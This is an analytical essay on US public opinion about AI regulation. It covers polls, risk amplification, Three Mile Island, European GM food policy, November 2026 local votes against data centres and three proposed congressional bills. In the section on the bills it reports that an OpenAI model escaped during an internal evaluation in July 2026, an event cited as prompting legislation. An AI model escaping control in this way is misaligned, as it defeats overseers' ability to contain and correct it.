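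The three polls also differ in who answered and how they described the safe option. "Careful" development is easier to support than "stricter regulation". None of the polls included a downside that people would feel themselves, such as a more expensive subscription or the loss of a tool they use at work.

Support for a measure depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters forced choices.

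| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by the government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a ban. Only 21% did when the alternative was standards, which 66% chose. A campaigner for a pause could truthfully cite the 63%, and an opponent the 21%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them (63 + 66 − 100) preferred a ban to no regulation and standards to a ban. Most voters seem to want some rules and to treat a ban as a fallback.

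People agree much less about who should regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they trusted most to do it, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A law has to give the job to somebody, so it could easily get less support than the general idea of "more regulation", which 66% want.

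### Many supporters, few of whom put AI first

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Navigator Research measured it by asking people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about the same as for crime or taxes. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare.

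Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation rose only six points, from 60% to 66%, while AI's salience tripled. In 2026, then, people mainly came to care more about AI rather than switch sides. Even so, a politician who ignores AI but lowers grocery prices will probably keep most of the voters who want AI regulation.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults online and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the population. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, fewer than chose nuclear war (42%), a pandemic (8%), climate change or asteroids. In a YouGov poll at about the same time, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The two results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is a more likely cause of extinction.

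The same survey shows that people can want regulation without being afraid. While 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate it as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. So at least 42% of adults wanted such an agency despite having little or no worry about AI in daily life. People who worried more, or who thought extinction more likely, were more in favour of a pause in AI research, but there was only weak evidence that they were more in favour of an agency.

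Support for an agency was not very stable either. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question three months earlier and found 55% in favour and 41% against. More than three years later, Congress has not created such an agency.

### When an accident becomes a signal

An accident can quickly draw attention to a neglected danger. Slovic's research on imaginary accidents suggested that people can see even one with few deaths as a sign of worse to come.

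In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed a theory of how the effects of an event spread through society, which they called the social amplification of risk. Most people hear about an event from journalists, scientists, campaigners and officials, who choose what to pass on and how to interpret it. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product or joining a protest. Their responses can lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, and damage trust in companies that had nothing to do with the event. The same process can also weaken a warning. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic notes that floods and earthquakes pose serious risks but generate little public demand for protection.

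Slovic also argues that public fear influences regulators. Most of the US Environmental Protection Agency's budget at the time went to hazardous waste, which the public considered the most serious environmental threat, although experts were more worried about hazards like indoor air pollution. This fits his argument, but people may also have feared the waste partly because the government was spending so much to clean it up.

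Social amplification is only one possible explanation for a strict rule. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews it alongside seven other frameworks, which point to influences such as national culture and how experts interpret the evidence. Amplification is also hard to disprove, since a researcher can usually find some newspaper or campaign group that passed on the alarm.

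### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, then demanded better training, clearer control rooms and stronger emergency plans. Public support for building more reactors fell, and by the early 1980s more Americans opposed new ones than supported them.

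The American nuclear industry began to decline before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, largely because of costs, so public fear after the accident did not start the decline. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, while interest rates and construction costs rose. Orders for new American reactors fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978.

The accident better explains the new safety rules, which came soon afterwards and dealt with faults that investigators had found. But even here, public fear may not have been decisive. Engineers who learned that operators could misread a control room would have wanted to fix the problem even if the public had been calm.

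The courts did not always take public fear into account. In 1982, voters in three nearby counties voted by a wide margin against restarting the plant's second, undamaged reactor. A residents' group argued in court that the regulator had to consider the psychological harm a restart would cause. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1983 that it did not, and the reactor restarted in 1985.

Opponents had more success where the new rules gave them a way to intervene. Reactors now needed workable evacuation plans, which local governments normally helped to prepare. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially. Fear of an accident was important, but opponents also needed a county government willing to act and a rule that made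 the county's cooperation valuable.

Distrust also played a part. The plant's owner and public officials gave conflicting accounts in the first days after the accident. According to Slovic, distrust of those who manage a risk is strongly linked to finding the risk unacceptable and to political activism against it.

### Modified food in Europe

Europe turned against genetically modified (GM) food without any comparable accident. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and they sold well.

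Trust in food regulators was also collapsing, because British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe and then acknowledged in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. In 1998, the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged the experiments flawed, but by then newspapers and campaigners had spread the claim widely. In Eurobarometer surveys, support for GM food fell in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999.

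The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. Several governments had said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM products, and the EU adopted such rules in 2003. Public opinion is a plausible cause of the halt, since opposition was growing at the time and the new rules let shoppers avoid GM food.

But other forces helped turn that opposition into policy. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against GM food and challenged it in court, and in 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended the approval of a GM maize. Supermarkets competed to remove GM ingredients, which cost them little because shoppers saw hardly any benefit in them. Trade law worked against this opposition. In 2006, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

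Cost helps explain why Europe stayed permissive about genetically modified (GM) animal feed. Its livestock farmers depended on imported soy, much of it GM, and replacing it would have been expensive. The EU kept allowing these imports and did not require labels on meat or milk from animals fed on them. If fear alone had determined policy, GM feed should have met as much resistance as GM food.

European caution extends beyond GM food. Clahsen and colleagues point out that the EU sets the same near-zero limit for almost all pesticides in drinking water, whereas the United States sets a limit for each one based on its toxicity and on costs and benefits. So part of what looks like fear of GM food may reflect a general preference for precaution.

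### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services) won 40 of 41 local votes across ten states. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the measures. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require developers to go through a review.

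The 40-to-1 result is a poor guide to national opinion. Of the 41 measures, nine were non-binding and 21 were in Ohio, including four in the town of Wilmington. Places also tend to hold such votes because a proposed project has already upset people.

The main complaints were about things residents would notice themselves. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, links the votes to electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought these problems for years. Water was a concern too. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for developments that cover more than 50 acres, or that use more than 20 megawatts of electricity or half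 a million gallons of water a day. The rule covers other large developments as well as data centres, so it is about resource use rather than the dangers of AI.

These are mostly diffuse harms, since a data centre can raise the neighbours' bills even if the AI it runs works perfectly. A local ban can protect those neighbours, but it does little about misuse, accidents or loss of control, because the developer can build in another county and run the same models there. Bans would slow AI development only if they spread widely enough to make computing power scarce.

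### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last column of the table is inferred from the powers each bill would create.

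| Bill | Main features | Dangers it addresses most directly |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Accidents and loss of control |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release; checks by independent organisations | Misuse and accidents after release |
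| FRONTIER Act | Checks by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Catastrophes, whatever their cause |

A licence that applies only at release can come too late to prevent loss of control. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped during an internal evaluation. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict even the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

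None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deals with lost jobs or with people becoming less able to think for themselves. Yet when Americans who rated AI's risks high explained why in their own words, the fear they mentioned most often was the erosion of human abilities and connections. About as many people want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control. The local votes don't address these fears either.

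### Did public opinion cause either?

Public support changed policy directly in the binding local measures, because the voters made the decision themselves. It is less clear whether they were voting against AI. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety standards. That drop of about a third suggests that some people see opposing data centres as a way to object to AI. But the poll question itself linked data centres to AI rules, and a voter worried about her water bill may not make that link. A better test would ask people in the same towns about a factory that used as much water and power.

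The bills are harder to trace to public opinion, though they do look like a response to a signal event. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill to let the government shut down risky models. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act mentioned the escape, which had happened "just this week". The following month, two representatives also cited the escape when they introduced a bill to monitor AI systems that can improve themselves (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

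The FRONTIER Act is too detailed to have been written in a week, so the incident probably gave its sponsors a good time and a good argument for introducing it, rather than the idea for it. The timing also doesn't suggest that public alarm came before the bills. Only 11% of Americans considered AI a top-five issue in August, after the first of these bills had appeared, and most of the rise in that share came later. Legislators may have reacted directly to the incident, as the public did, or may have expected voters to care about it soon.

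An alarming incident and large public majorities did not lead to a law before the November elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported around the same time that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

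Sponsors' explanations are weak evidence of whether public opinion influenced them, because politicians like to say the public is behind them. When the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors released its outline, only Sara Jacobs mentioned that Americans were concerned (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Don Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings, and Celeste Maloy said companies should show they had done their homework. Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act in December, had also emphasised warnings from experts and executives (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

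Organised groups are another possible cause. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking them to set binding standards, require independent audits and preserve strong state laws. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Most voters also want states to keep some power over AI, so either public opinion or pressure from these groups could explain this result.

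Congress can also side with the public on AI when few people consider it a top issue. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Five months later, only 7% of Americans counted AI among their top five issues. Many state officials had opposed the ban, which would have limited their own powers.

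American policy has generally not followed public preferences closely. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the US emphasis on innovation and self-regulation is further from what people want than the approaches of the EU or China. They also found that people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs prefer safety to innovation less strongly than others do. If politicians hear more from such people, this could explain part of the gap, although the study did not test that. The gap may narrow now that AI is a more prominent issue. Senator Bernie Sanders said after the elections that AI had become "a major campaign issue" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

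An experiment could test whether legislators respond to public opinion on AI. Butler and Nickerson published a similar experiment from New Mexico in 2011. They surveyed voters about a spending proposal, then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could do the same before a vote on an AI bill, and could also tell legislators how highly voters in their districts ranked the issue.
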